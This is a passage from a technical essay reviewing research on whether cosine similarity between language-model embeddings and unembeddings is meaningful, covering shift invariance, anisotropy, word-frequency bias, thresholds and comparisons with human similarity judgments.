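Nielsen (2026) uses this in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* to prove that for any two unembeddings in any softmax model, another model gives identical probabilities for every input but has a cosine of 1 or −1 for that pair. For example, the unembeddings (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to both gives (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. Adding (0, −1.5) to the original pair instead gives (1, −1) and (0.5, −0.5), whose cosine is 1.

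With a hidden state of (2, 1), the original unembeddings give scores of 2.5 and 2. After the shift that changes the cosine to −1, the scores are 0.25 and −0.25. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, so the first token is still about 1.65 times as likely as the second.

Shifting all the vectors by the same amount is equivalent to moving the origin, the point from which cosine measures angles. The two unembeddings point in opposite directions (cosine -1) if the origin is on the straight line between their tips, and in the same direction (cosine 1) if it is on that line beyond either tip. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so moving the origin doesn't change its output.

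An obvious remedy is mean-centring, which subtracts the average unembedding from each one. Adding *v* to every unembedding also moves the average by *v*, so the subtraction removes it. All the shifted versions of a model therefore have the same cosines after centring. This meets a requirement that Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues draw from identifiability theory in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*: a measure of similarity should not change when the vectors change in a way that does not affect the model's probabilities.

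However, even a well-defined cosine may not be informative about probabilities. Consider a model with only three tokens, whose unembeddings are (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, −2). These already average to zero. The cosine between the first two is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Yet for a hidden state of (0, 2), the scores are 2, 2 and −4, and the first two tokens each get a probability of almost 0.5. These two tokens are similar in one reasonable sense, because the model gives them equal probability of filling the same gap in a sentence, even though their cosine is strongly negative.

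Two tokens whose unembeddings have a high cosine can also get very different probabilities, even when all the unembeddings have the same length. The vectors (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) have a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.98. For a hidden state of (0, 30), their scores are 3 and −3, so the model gives one token about 400 times the probability of the other. A small difference in direction has a large effect when the hidden state is long and points along that difference. Nielsen concludes that neither centring the unembeddings nor giving them equal lengths makes cosine a guide to which tokens get high probability together.

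A later version of the work, *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026), presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference, adds a more positive result. It applies to classifiers, such as word2vec, that make a separate yes-or-no decision about each label. These classifiers count a label as present when its dot product with the hidden state is positive, which happens whenever the angle between the two is less than 90 degrees. Length doesn't affect this, so the pairwise cosines between labels determine which combinations the classifier can produce. For instance, two labels with a cosine of −1 can never both be present. This gives the older practice of comparing word2vec vectors somewhat more support than comparing a modern model's unembeddings, although the result covers only which combinations are possible, not which are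 likely.

A language model ranks tokens from most to least likely, and the cosines between unembeddings do not determine which rankings are possible. For example, suppose three tokens have unembeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With a hidden state of (1, 1), the third token scores highest. Shortening its unembedding to (0.5, 0.5) leaves all three cosines the same, but its score is now always the average of the other two, so it can never be the most likely token. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the possible rankings depend on the cosines between *differences* of unembeddings. Differences matter because a model ranks "crane" above "heron" when its hidden state has a positive dot product with the unembedding of "crane" minus that of "heron".

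### What the proofs apply to

Nielsen's proof concerns unembeddings. Shifting them does not change any hidden state, so the proof does not undermine a study that takes cosines between hidden states. It also does not apply directly to input token embeddings, because adding a vector to those would normally change everything the model computes afterwards.

Cosines between hidden states may also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Cain (2026) points out that an invertible linear transformation of a hidden state can leave a network's function intact if the next set of weights applies the inverse. This generalizes the recommender argument by replacing *D* with any invertible matrix, and it can likewise change the cosines. Most language models rescale their hidden states between layers, which limits the transformations that can be undone exactly. Cain's argument is therefore a reason to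 check whether a finding depends on the choice of coordinates, but it doesn't justify dismissing all cosines between hidden states.

Steck and colleagues prove their result only for linear models. They expect, but do not show, that deep networks have similar or worse problems, because different layers may have different regularizers. They also suggest training on cosine as a remedy, as the makers of most text-embedding models do. Rescaling the dimensions of such a model would change the cosines that its loss depends on, so neither proof shows that its cosines are arbitrary. The ambiguity lies mostly in the chat model, which may have several tables of similarities consistent with the same answers, while the embedding model may have one definite table.

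Even for the models they do cover, the proofs are about sets of weights that could exist. An actual model has only one set, and the cosines between its vectors may be quite informative if training happened to arrange those vectors well. How often this happens is an empirical question.

### A vector that every token shares

Trained models often have the kind of shift that Nielsen's proof permits. *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* (Nanda, 2023) charts the cosines between 5,000 random token embeddings from GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters. The average was above 0.9, while in GPT-2 Small, a model of about the same size, it was close to 0.3. Taken at face value, the higher average would mean that GPT-Neo represents almost all words as near-synonyms.

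GPT-Neo's token embeddings have a very large mean vector, which inflates the cosines between them. A typical embedding has a cosine of about 0.95 with this mean, so most of each embedding is a component that all the others share. For example, the vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a cosine of −1. Adding (3, 0) to both gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Subtracting their mean, (3, 0), restores the cosine of −1.

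For vectors of length 1 that all have the same cosine *c* with the shared direction, the effect is easy to write down. Let *r* be the cosine between the parts of two vectors that remain after removing the shared part. Then

$$\cos(a,b)=c^2+(1-c^2)\,r$$

With *c* = 0.95, this is about 0.90 + 0.10*r*. Two tokens with nothing else in common have a cosine of 0.90, which matches the average Nanda observed. If their remaining parts have a cosine of 0.5, the tokens have a cosine of 0.95, and if their remaining parts are opposites, 0.80. Because of the shared vector, cosines fall between 0.80 and 1 instead of between −1 and 1.

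The size of this shared vector is almost no evidence of how GPT-Neo relates words. GPT-Neo adds a position vector to each token embedding before processing it, so, as Nanda notes, the shared vector could be in the position vectors instead. Subtracting it from every token embedding and adding it to every position vector would leave their sums unchanged. If the model also uses the token embeddings as its unembeddings, the shift has no effect there either, by Nielsen's argument. The resulting model would write exactly the same text as GPT-Neo, but its token embeddings would have an average cosine near zero. Nanda has no firm explanation for why the shared vector is so large in one model and smaller in the other.

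Hidden states are anisotropic too. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this in every layer of three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh passed sentences through each model, sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random, and averaged the cosines between their hidden states. The average would have been 0 if the vectors had pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. It was above 0 in every layer of all three models except ELMo's input layer.

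The same two words in GPT-2 could have a cosine of 0.6 in one layer and 0.99 in a later one without being any more similar in the later layer. Ethayarajh therefore recommends comparing every cosine with the average for random words in the same layer. Suppose that one word's hidden states in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, while those of random words in the same layer average 0.99. The one word's hidden states are then further apart than those of unrelated words, although 0.95 on its own would normally suggest that context hardly affects them.

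Ethayarajh suggests that anisotropy might be a by-product of processing context, because it is generally higher in later layers. But context can't be the only cause, because GPT-Neo's token embeddings are anisotropic before the model has processed any context.

Newer models differ from one another just as much. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed the cosines between token embeddings in dozens of open models and found two groups, one where the average is typically between 0.1 and 0.9 and one where it is near zero. Models from the same family can fall into different groups. Guha reports that the average plus two standard deviations is 0.21 for Qwen3 4B but 0.06 for Qwen3 8B, and 0.29 for Llama 3.2 3B but 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B. A cosine of 0.15 between two tokens would therefore be unremarkable in Qwen3 4B but very high in Qwen3 8B.

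Nearly all the models in the high-cosine group use one table for both token embeddings and unembeddings. Guha suspects that this double use keeps the vectors from spreading out. Nielsen's proof suggests that the model's output side may also contribute, because it doesn't push training to remove a shared vector. Neither explanation is complete, since some models with one table are in the low-cosine group and some with two are in the high-cosine group. Guha also finds that in models with two tables, a token's embedding and its unembedding are usually close to perpendicular. In such a model, the cosine between "birds" and "reptiles" could differ greatly depending on which table a researcher used.

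Mean-centring removes a vector shared by all the embeddings, but the result depends on which items go into the mean. The example above, where centring restored a cosine of −1, is a little misleading because centring *any* two different vectors on their own mean gives −1. If *n* vectors have equal lengths after centring, the average cosine between them is always −1/(*n* − 1). A researcher who embeds only "birds", "reptiles" and "tools", and centres them on their own mean, would therefore get cosines averaging about −0.5 whatever the words meant. Computing the mean over thousands of varied words avoids this. The choice of words still matters, since centring on a list of only animals would also remove whatever the animals have in common.

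### Frequent words in BERT

A shared vector affects all pairs similarly, but word frequency is a more awkward problem because it can lower the cosines of only some pairs. The main evidence for this comes from a study of BERT, a 2018 model now mainly of historical interest, in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022).

Zhou and colleagues used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had marked whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The researchers averaged BERT's last four hidden states for the word in each sentence, took the cosine of the two averages, and compared it with how often the word occurred in BERT's training text. Each doubling of frequency was associated with a drop in cosine of 0.011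 for pairs with the same meaning and 0.014 for pairs with different meanings. At that rate, a word a thousand times as frequent as another would have a cosine about 0.1 lower when both words keep their meaning across the two sentences or both change it. The drop remained after the researchers controlled for how many senses the word has, whether it is a noun or a verb, and whether it has the same form in both sentences.

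A drop of 0.1 is enough to cause many errors if a researcher uses a fixed cut-off. Zhou and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.8 because it best separated pairs with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings. Among the most frequent tenth of the examples, the experts judged 54% of pairs to have the same meaning, but only 25% of pairs had a cosine above 0.8.

Another dataset had human ratings of similarity from 1 to 10, including for pairs of different words, such as "dance" and "sing", which is closer to comparing two concepts. For different words, cosine rose by about 0.02 with each extra point in the human rating and fell by about 0.008 with each doubling of the words' frequency. So a roughly sixfold difference in the frequency of both words can cancel a full point of human-judged similarity. Still, frequency by itself accounted for only 6% of the variance in the cosines between different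 words, while human ratings accounted for about 31%.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the cause is how widely each word's vectors are scattered. For 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences each and measured the radius of the smallest ball that would contain all ten vectors. The radius tended to be larger for more frequent words, with a correlation of 0.62. They give a geometric argument for why this would lower the cosines, but it covers only vectors with two entries, and BERT's have 768. A simple correction, adding frequency to a formula that predicts human ratings from cosine, raised the share of variance explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

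Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, found the same pattern in another version of BERT and tried a different correction. They noticed that frequent words tend to have longer average vectors, and reduced the influence of length according to each word's frequency. This roughly halved the drop in cosine, so it only partly solved the problem, despite the paper's title. On new examples, the share of same-meaning pairs that the method recognized rose from 75% to 84%, but the share of its positive judgments that were correct fell from 64% to 61%. Length alone also can't explain the effect, because cosine ignores it. The explanation works only if the dot products between frequent words fail to grow along with their lengths.

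There is little reason to assume that other models have the same bias. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues acknowledge that both their study and the original one tested only BERT, and only in English. *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (2023) reports nearly the opposite pattern in a model that processes text as images, where frequent words tended to have higher cosines with one another than rare words did. That comparison doesn't account for how similar the words really are, so it doesn't strictly contradict the BERT result, but it suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the model.

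Cosine also misses some of the similarity information in BERT's vectors. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, trained a classifier to recognize words from their hidden states in BERT, and treated two words as similar if the classifier tended to confuse them. On three standard sets of word pairs, this measure correlated better with human ratings than cosine did (0.66 versus 0.59, 0.67 versus 0.54, and 0.44 versus 0.39). Cosine gives the same score in both directions, but the classifier's confusions can make "cat" more similar to "animal" than "animal" is to "cat", as people tend to judge.

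### Raw scores, thresholds and rankings

Most of these measurements come from generative models and BERT, but a researcher who uses embedding cosines needs to know how text-embedding models compare. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 models on seven datasets of sentence pairs. Some were embedding models trained on cosine and others were plain language models whose hidden states Parupudi turned into one vector per text. These are five of them:

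| Model | Trained on cosine | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | yes | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| BGE-large | yes | 0.31 | 0.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 0.41 | 2.6% |
| E5-large | yes | 0.70 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | 41.1% |

A cosine of 0.6 would be far above the average for random texts in all-MiniLM-L6 but below the average in E5-large. Reporting that two concepts "have a similarity of 0.6" is therefore uninformative without the model's name and its average for unrelated pairs. The pair's percentile among a few thousand random pairs from the same model would be more useful. For example, birds and reptiles might be closer than 97% of those pairs.

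Thresholds have the same weakness, since a cutoff of 0.5 for related concepts would accept almost nothing in one model and almost everything in another. A threshold needs to be set separately for each model, using pairs whose similarity people have judged. Parupudi's results suggest that this works reasonably well. Fitting one curve from raw scores to human labels shrank the differences in average error between 19 ways of measuring similarity to about a twentieth of their original size. But such a curve treats all pairs with the same cosine alike, so if a model has a frequency bias like BERT's, a single threshold would still be too strict for common words.

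Rankings are safer, but anisotropy can still change them. In the formula for a shared vector, a higher *r* always gives a higher cosine, so the order of the pairs stays the same, but only if all the vectors contain the shared direction in the same proportion. For example, (3, 1), (3, 4) and (3, −0.5) share the vector (3, 0). The first has a cosine of 0.82 with the second and 0.88 with the third, so the third seems closer. Subtracting the shared vector leaves (0, 1), (0, 4) and (0, −0.5), and the cosines become 1 and −1. The third vector ranked higher only because it consisted almost entirely of the shared part.

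Whether this happens in practice depends more on how a model's vectors vary than on their average cosine. E5-large has a high average, but no single dimension dominates the variation among its vectors. Parupudi found ten such models, and on them no other simple similarity measure ranked pairs noticeably better than cosine. In the other nine, one dimension held at least 1% of the variance, and measures that limit the influence of large entries beat cosine by about 0.05 in rank correlation with human labels. GPT-2 was the worst case, with 41% of its variance in one dimension. Most models trained on cosine were in the first group, but E5-Mistral-7B was not, so training on cosine doesn't guarantee good rankings.

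Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised cosine's average rank correlation in the nine affected models from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions barely changed the other measures' advantage over cosine, which supports the idea that a few dominant directions cause cosine's lower scores. Removing the top ten directions slightly lowered the scores of the ten better models, by 0.014 on average, apparently because those directions carry information about meaning. Such corrections therefore shouldn't be applied automatically. A researcher who ranks category names can instead compute the ranking with and without centring, and check whether the lowest-ranked pairs are just those containing the most common words. If the order of birds, reptiles and tools changes between the two versions, the ranking depends at least as much on the method as on the model.

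## Where embedding scores match human judgments and where they do not

Researchers sometimes check embedding cosines against people's judgments before using them, and in some of these checks the two agree. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) studied conceptual pacts, the shared names two people settle on for something unfamiliar. In 151 pairs, people described abstract figures made of geometric shapes, first separately and then in a game where one partner picked out the figure the other was describing. After the game, partners described even the figures they had never discussed in more similar ways. The study measured similarity as the cosine between embeddings from text-embedding-ada-002, an older OpenAI model.

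To validate this measure, Ji and colleagues showed 31 other people two pairs of descriptions at a time and asked which pair was more similar in meaning, or whether they were equally similar. Both pairs came from the same game, one from before the partners played and one from after. The cosines matched the majority answer in 83.6% of 1,447 comparisons, compared with 66.1% using Sentence-BERT, an older open embedding model.

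Ji and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts people's answers from the difference between the two pairs' cosines. The coefficient was 18.70, with a 95% interval from 16.57 to 21.04. An increase of 0.1 in the first pair's cosine advantage therefore adds 1.87 to the log odds of an answer favouring that pair, which multiplies the odds by about 6.5. This would raise a 50% probability of choosing the first pair to about 87%.

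The interval is far from zero, so the relationship is real, but the size of the coefficient depends on how widely the model's cosines vary. Compressing the cosines into half their range would double the coefficient without changing any predictions. The scale also affects the comparison with Sentence-BERT. Ji and colleagues counted "equally similar" as correct whenever the two cosines differed by less than 0.1, which is an easier test for a model whose cosines vary little. In the regression, which adjusts to each model's scale, Ada's advantage was only 5.1 units of log probability over the whole dataset, which raises the probability of a typical answer by about a third of one percent. Much of the 17-point gap in accuracy may therefore come from the scoring rule.

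Still, this is a reasonable use of embeddings. Ji and colleagues wanted to know how similar the descriptions would seem to people, and they checked the embedding scores against people's judgments of similarity, using the same kind of text as in the experiment.

### Meaning, form and facts

Agreement is weaker for longer texts on the same topic. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim, based largely on embedding similarity, that different chat models give nearly the same answers. They took 90 pairs of answers, each pair sharing a prompt. Three people rated each pair's overall similarity from 1 to 5, and in a second round three people rated similarity in meaning and in form separately.

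Both meaning and form affected people's overall ratings. The correlation between meaning and overall similarity was .714 with form held constant, and the correlation between form and overall similarity was .326 with meaning held constant. Cosines from Qwen3-Embedding-8B correlated at .417 with the meaning ratings and at .140 with the form ratings, which was not statistically significant. People rated one pair with a cosine of 0.852 at 2 out of 5 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. Whether both answers used lists strongly affected people's judgments of form but barely affected the cosine.

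Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation with meaning to .606. So the model can capture more of the meaning than its whole-answer cosines reflect, and some is probably lost when it compresses several paragraphs into one vector. Even BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, reached .538. With only 90 pairs, the exact order of these measures is uncertain. The test is also hard for embeddings because the two answers in each pair share a topic. A set that mixed answers about cooking with answers about tax law would have given a higher correlation.

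How similar different models' answers appear depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on a scale where 1 means that answers from different models are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and 0 means that they are as different as randomly chosen answers. The models scored 0.905 by embedding similarity but 0.341 by BLEU. The embedding score alone would suggest that the models were almost interchangeable.

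Cosine similarity can also stay high when a small change makes a text false. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) had a language model rewrite passages from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts and other sources in two ways. One version was a near-copy with a single fact changed, such as a beryllium surface in place of a magnesium one. The other kept the facts but changed the wording. A small embedding model with 80 million parameters gave the altered copy a higher cosine with the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 test cases. The average cosine was 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the faithful rewrites.

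Adeola decided which version should count as closer and did not ask people, so this is not quite a failure to match human judgment. The rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, and many readers might say that the beryllium version is more similar overall. Length doesn't explain everything, though, since even the least expanded quarter of the rewrites scored on average 0.12 lower than the altered copies. The result does show that, at least in this model, two texts can have a cosine of 0.99 and still contradict each other on a fact. This matters when embedding definitions of concepts instead of their names, because similarly worded definitions could get a high cosine even if they disagree about something essential.

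Adeola then trained the model to put the faithful rewrites closer, which raised the share of cases where they had the higher cosine from 0.42% to 29.37%. But the training made the model worse at other comparisons. A classifier that used the model's vectors to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither fell from 71% to 53% accuracy. The training had taught the model to treat missing information as a difference, but a sentence can follow from another while leaving out most of its details.

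Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, tested whether embeddings capture the similarities that experts care about. Teachers and chat models had commented on students' mathematical reasoning and on student essays. Experienced teachers then saw three comments at a time and picked the odd one out, judging the maths comments by what they said about the student's understanding and the essay comments by what they asked the student to change. Nam and colleagues compared these choices with predictions from 16 embedding models and from chat models that did the same task. They measured disagreement by Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap:

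| Method | Maths comments | Essay comments |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing uniformly | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| OpenAI's Ada embeddings | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

Nam and colleagues turned cosines into predictions in a way that makes it almost inevitable that the embeddings will seem to do no better than guessing. They set the probability that a comment is the odd one out to the cosine between the other two comments, divided by the sum of all three cosines. Suppose comments A and B have a cosine of 0.9, and each has a cosine of 0.8 with C. C is clearly the odd one out, but the formula gives it a probability of only 0.9/2.5, or 0.36, and gives 0.32 to each of the others. If the experts always chose C, the distance would be 0.632, barely better than the 0.650 for guessing. A model with cosines like these could rank every set of three correctly and still score only slightly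 better than guessing. GPT-4.1 avoided this problem because it named a comment directly, five times per set.

For the maths comments, similarity scores from the embedding models correlated with one another but not significantly with GPT-4.1's judgments of the same pairs, a result that does not depend on the scale of the cosines. It held whether GPT-4.1 rated pairs directly or picked odd ones out. So the embedding scores and GPT-4.1's judgments measured different things, at least on this material. GPT-4.1 was closer to the experts, agreeing with their majority choice on 71% of the sets they found easy and 44% of those they found difficult, where guessing would give 33%.

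Nam and colleagues suspect that writing style is part of the reason. When they rewrote two informal comments in a more formal style without changing the content, the comments' similarity scores rose by 17% to 82% in five embedding models, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1. Two comments are a very small sample, and percentage changes look larger when the original cosine is low, but an increase is what one would expect from a model that also encodes style.

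### Similar things and related things

A dog and a bone are closely related but not very similar, whereas an alligator and a crocodile are both related and similar. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built *SimLex-999*, a set of human similarity ratings, because earlier benchmarks had mixed similarity with relatedness. They asked raters to disregard association, so "Freud" and "psychology" get a low score.

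Opposites are a hard case for vectors learned from text. People write "hot" and "cold" in much the same sentences, so a model that learns from context is likely to give them similar vectors. But the human ratings in SimLex-999 are low for opposites. *De-Conflated Semantic Representations* (2016) lists 2.47 out of 10 for "sunset" and "sunrise" and 3.33 for "man" and "woman", about the same as for "air" and "molecule" (3.05). The paper raised its system's correlation with the ratings from .54 to .61 just by dividing the system's score for every pair of opposites by five. This correction needed a dictionary to identify the opposites because the system's scores did not separate them from synonyms well enough.

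But the low scores also depend on the question being asked. De Deyne (2024), in *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 two sets of instructions for rating word pairs from 0 to 20. The relatedness instructions used 19 as an example rating for "cold" and "hot", while the similarity instructions used 4. Both ratings are sensible, but a single cosine can't match both, so we can't judge whether an embedding model handles opposites correctly without specifying which relation the cosine is meant to measure.

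Words with little connection to one another are another difficult case. The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that any two things are similar in countless ways, so a claim of similarity is empty unless it comes with a respect in which they are similar. If so, people should disagree about which two of "hyena", "radish" and "somersault" are most related. In fact they agree quite well. De Deyne reanalysed the choices of 40 people on 100 such sets of randomly chosen nouns, along with sets from the same category, such as fruits or vehicles (concrete) and emotions or sciences (abstract). These are the correlations between the predictions of three methods and the share of people who chose each pair:

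| Kind of set | word2vec | Network of human word associations | GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | .52 | .76 | .84 |
| Concrete, same category | .64 | .76 | .81 |
| Abstract, same category | .62 | .82 | .77 |

When researchers split the participants in half, the two halves' choices correlated at more than .90, so disagreement among people doesn't explain word2vec's lower scores. Many standard benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because they mix very similar pairs with very dissimilar ones. But comparing word2vec with GPT-4 has the same problem as the earlier comparison of BERT with GPT-3.5, since both the model and the measure differ. The table also includes no modern text-embedding model.

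For random words, GPT-4's ratings of relatedness predicted people's choices slightly better than its ratings of similarity did (.85 against .80). For concrete words from the same category, its similarity ratings were slightly better (.77 against .74), although the participants had always answered a question about relatedness. People seem to consider different things when comparing two fruits than when comparing a hyena with a radish. Chat models may weigh similarity and relatedness differently from people. The examples in *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) suggest that people sometimes match "cat" with "meow", while language models more often match it with "rat".

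Embedding cosines sometimes predict human behaviour at least as well as a chat model's ratings do. Rojewska's bachelor's thesis, *Predicting Human Semantic Priming Using Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), studied semantic priming, the tendency to recognize a word faster just after seeing a related one. Cosines from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large predicted which word pairs would produce more priming in English and Polish, while ratings from GPT-4o-mini did not add enough to be useful. The best single predictor was an older fastText model trained on film and television subtitles. Priming is fast and largely automatic, so it may depend more on which words occur together than on considered judgment. Human similarity can be measured in several ways, and a score that predicts one of these measurements well may predict another badly.

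### Which item comes first

Cosine gives the same score whichever item comes first. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments depend on the order. People more readily say that an ellipse is like a circle than that a circle is like an ellipse, and they rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites this argument as the reason representing similarity as closeness in a space has been controversial in cognitive science.

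Tversky proposed that people compare features. In Tversky's contrast model, as given in *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026), similarity rises with the features that two items share and falls with those that only one of them has:

$$\text{similarity of } a \text{ to } b=\theta\,f(\text{shared})-\alpha\,f(\text{only } a)-\beta\,f(\text{only } b)$$

The function *f* measures how much a set of features matters, and *θ*, *α* and *β* are weights. The model produces asymmetry when *α* is larger than *β*, which means people pay more attention to the item they are asking about than to the one they compare it with.

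As an invented example, let *f* count features, and suppose someone thinks of 4 features that North Korea and China share, 2 that only North Korea has, and 10 that only China has. With *θ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 5 − 0.2 = −1.2. China's 10 distinctive features lower the score by 5 when China comes first, but by only 1 when it comes second. The asymmetry would disappear if *α* and *β* were equal, or if both countries had the same number of distinctive features.

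Some embedding models, such as Qwen3's, treat queries and documents differently, so the score can change when the two items switch places. This asymmetry comes from the input format, and there is no particular reason to expect it to depend on how prominent each item is, as the asymmetry in human judgments does.

To describe a chat model, we need to know whether it shares the human asymmetry. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, on the country pairs from an early study by Tversky and Itamar Gati. In the original study, one group of people rated the similarity of 21 pairs from 0 to 20, and another group rated the same pairs with the two countries swapped. The models rated the pairs in both orders, with three wordings of the question and four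 temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are), for a total of 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature.

They looked for combinations in which ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first, and in which the difference disappeared when the model saw both orders in one prompt. They report nine, though their table lists only eight. That is not many more than chance would produce, since at a 5% significance level about five of the 96 combinations would pass the first test even if order had no effect on any model's ratings. With the wording closest to the original, GPT-4 passed at one of four temperatures. Twenty-one pairs might be too few to detect a small effect, so the models may have a weak version of the human tendency.

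The symmetry of cosine therefore seems to be a bigger problem for predicting human judgments than for predicting these chat models' ratings. The models' ratings often changed with the order of the countries, but not reliably in the same direction as people's. A researcher who compares cosines with a chat model's ratings should average the ratings from both orders, since the cosine is the same in either order.

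### What else is under comparison

The topic also affects how similar two things seem. Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a bear and a bull, which are alike as large animals but opposites in a discussion of financial markets. They suspected that embeddings trained on all kinds of text blend such contexts and so match none of them well.

To test this, they trained word2vec on Wikipedia articles about nature, and separately on articles about transport. They then compared the cosines with people's ratings of all 45 pairs of ten animals and all 45 pairs of ten vehicles. The table gives the correlations, along with those of models trained on general text:

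| Training text | Words | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature articles (word2vec) | 70 million | .71 | .58 |
| Transport articles (word2vec) | 50 million | .10 | .71 |
| All of English Wikipedia (word2vec) | 2 billion | .15 | .64 |
| Web pages (GloVe) | 42 billion | .21 | .51 |
| Wikipedia and books (BERT) | 3 billion | .42 | .67 |

For animals, a model trained on a small set of nature articles matched human judgments far better than models trained on up to 600 times as much general text. Adding transport articles to the nature articles lowered the correlation with human judgments from .71 to .53.

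Iordan and colleagues interpret the advantage of training on specialized text as evidence that context directs people's attention to particular features. Word ambiguity is a simpler explanation that might account for part of the advantage. The animals included "bear", "duck" and "seal", which have other meanings in general text that are rare in articles about animals. Word2vec has only one vector per word, so training on nature articles partly just selects the right meaning. They note that the animal names tended to have more meanings than the vehicle names, and the advantage was indeed much smaller for vehicles. With ten items in each group, a few ambiguous names can make a large difference.

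A modern embedding model can use surrounding text to distinguish the meanings of "seal", but a researcher who enters only the word provides no such text. Entering "seal (the animal)" might help, but it would also change the vector in ways unrelated to seals, because every item would then share the words "the animal".

### Instructions, weights and other formulas

An obvious reply to Goodman and Tversky is to state the respect in which two things should be similar. Nam and colleagues did this when they asked GPT-4.1 what each comment was meant to make the student change and told it to disregard tone and length. The embedding models got only the comments, so the chat model had a better description of the task as well as a different way of answering it. Giving GPT-4.1 more background about education did not improve its judgments. Many newer embedding models also accept instructions, and giving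 them the same description would be a fairer test. Even then, chat models' answers would still depend on the respect named, so a researcher would have to use the same respect in both measurements and report it with the result.

Another reply is that the vectors contain the right information but cosine weights it badly. Cosine weights every dimension equally, whereas people comparing animals may care a lot about size and very little about other things. Iordan and colleagues therefore extracted specific features from the vectors. For size, they subtracted the vectors of small animals such as "rat" and "rabbit" from those of large animals such as "elephant" and "giraffe", then averaged the differences to get a direction from small to large. The position of "bear" along this direction is its predicted size. They did the same for 11 other animal features, including how dangerous and how furry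 the animals are, and for 12 vehicle features.

They then used regression to weight each feature. To avoid testing the weights on the ratings that produced them, they set aside the nine pairs involving one animal, fitted the weights to the other 36, predicted the ratings for the nine, and repeated this for each animal. The best correlations rose to .75 for animals and .78 for vehicles, about 90% of what agreement among the raters would allow. Correlations were lower when the 12 features had equal weights or when weights were fitted to the 100 original dimensions. However, Richie and Bhatia's 2021 study, as described by De Deyne, raised the correlation with human ratings from .53 to .73 by weighting the original dimensions separately for each category.

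These results suggest that an embedding model can contain the relevant knowledge even when its cosines correlate poorly with human judgments. They don't make the plain cosine more accurate, because the weights come from human ratings and add information about people that the original vectors did not have. To predict a chat model's judgments this way, a researcher would have to fit the weights to that model's ratings. That could be worthwhile if a few hundred ratings were enough to predict thousands more, but it would no longer be a substitute for asking the chat model.

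It is also possible to keep the vectors and replace the formula. Ai (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proposes a measure called recos, which divides the dot product by a different quantity:

$$\mathrm{recos}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u^{\uparrow}\cdot v^{\updownarrow}|}$$

Here *u*↑ is *u* with the entries sorted from smallest to largest. The entries of *v* are sorted the same way if the dot product is positive, and the opposite way if it is negative. The denominator is the largest size the dot product could have, given its sign, if the entries could be rearranged. Recos is therefore 1 whenever the two vectors rank their dimensions in the same order, while cosine is 1 only if the vectors are proportional. For example, (1, 5.5, 2, 4) and (1, 8.5, 2, 4) have a cosine of 0.98 and a recos of 1, because in both vectors the second entry is the largest, followed by the fourth, third and first.

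Ai compared cosine similarity and Recos using 11 embedding models and seven sets of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Recos had the higher rank correlation with the ratings in 71 of the 77 combinations, but the improvement was tiny. With correlations multiplied by 100, the average rose from 65.83 to 66.12. The gains were about 0.1 points for BGE, E5 and GTE, which are general-purpose text-embedding models. The gap between GTE and E5 under plain cosine was 11 points in GTE's favor, about a hundred times the gain from changing the formula.

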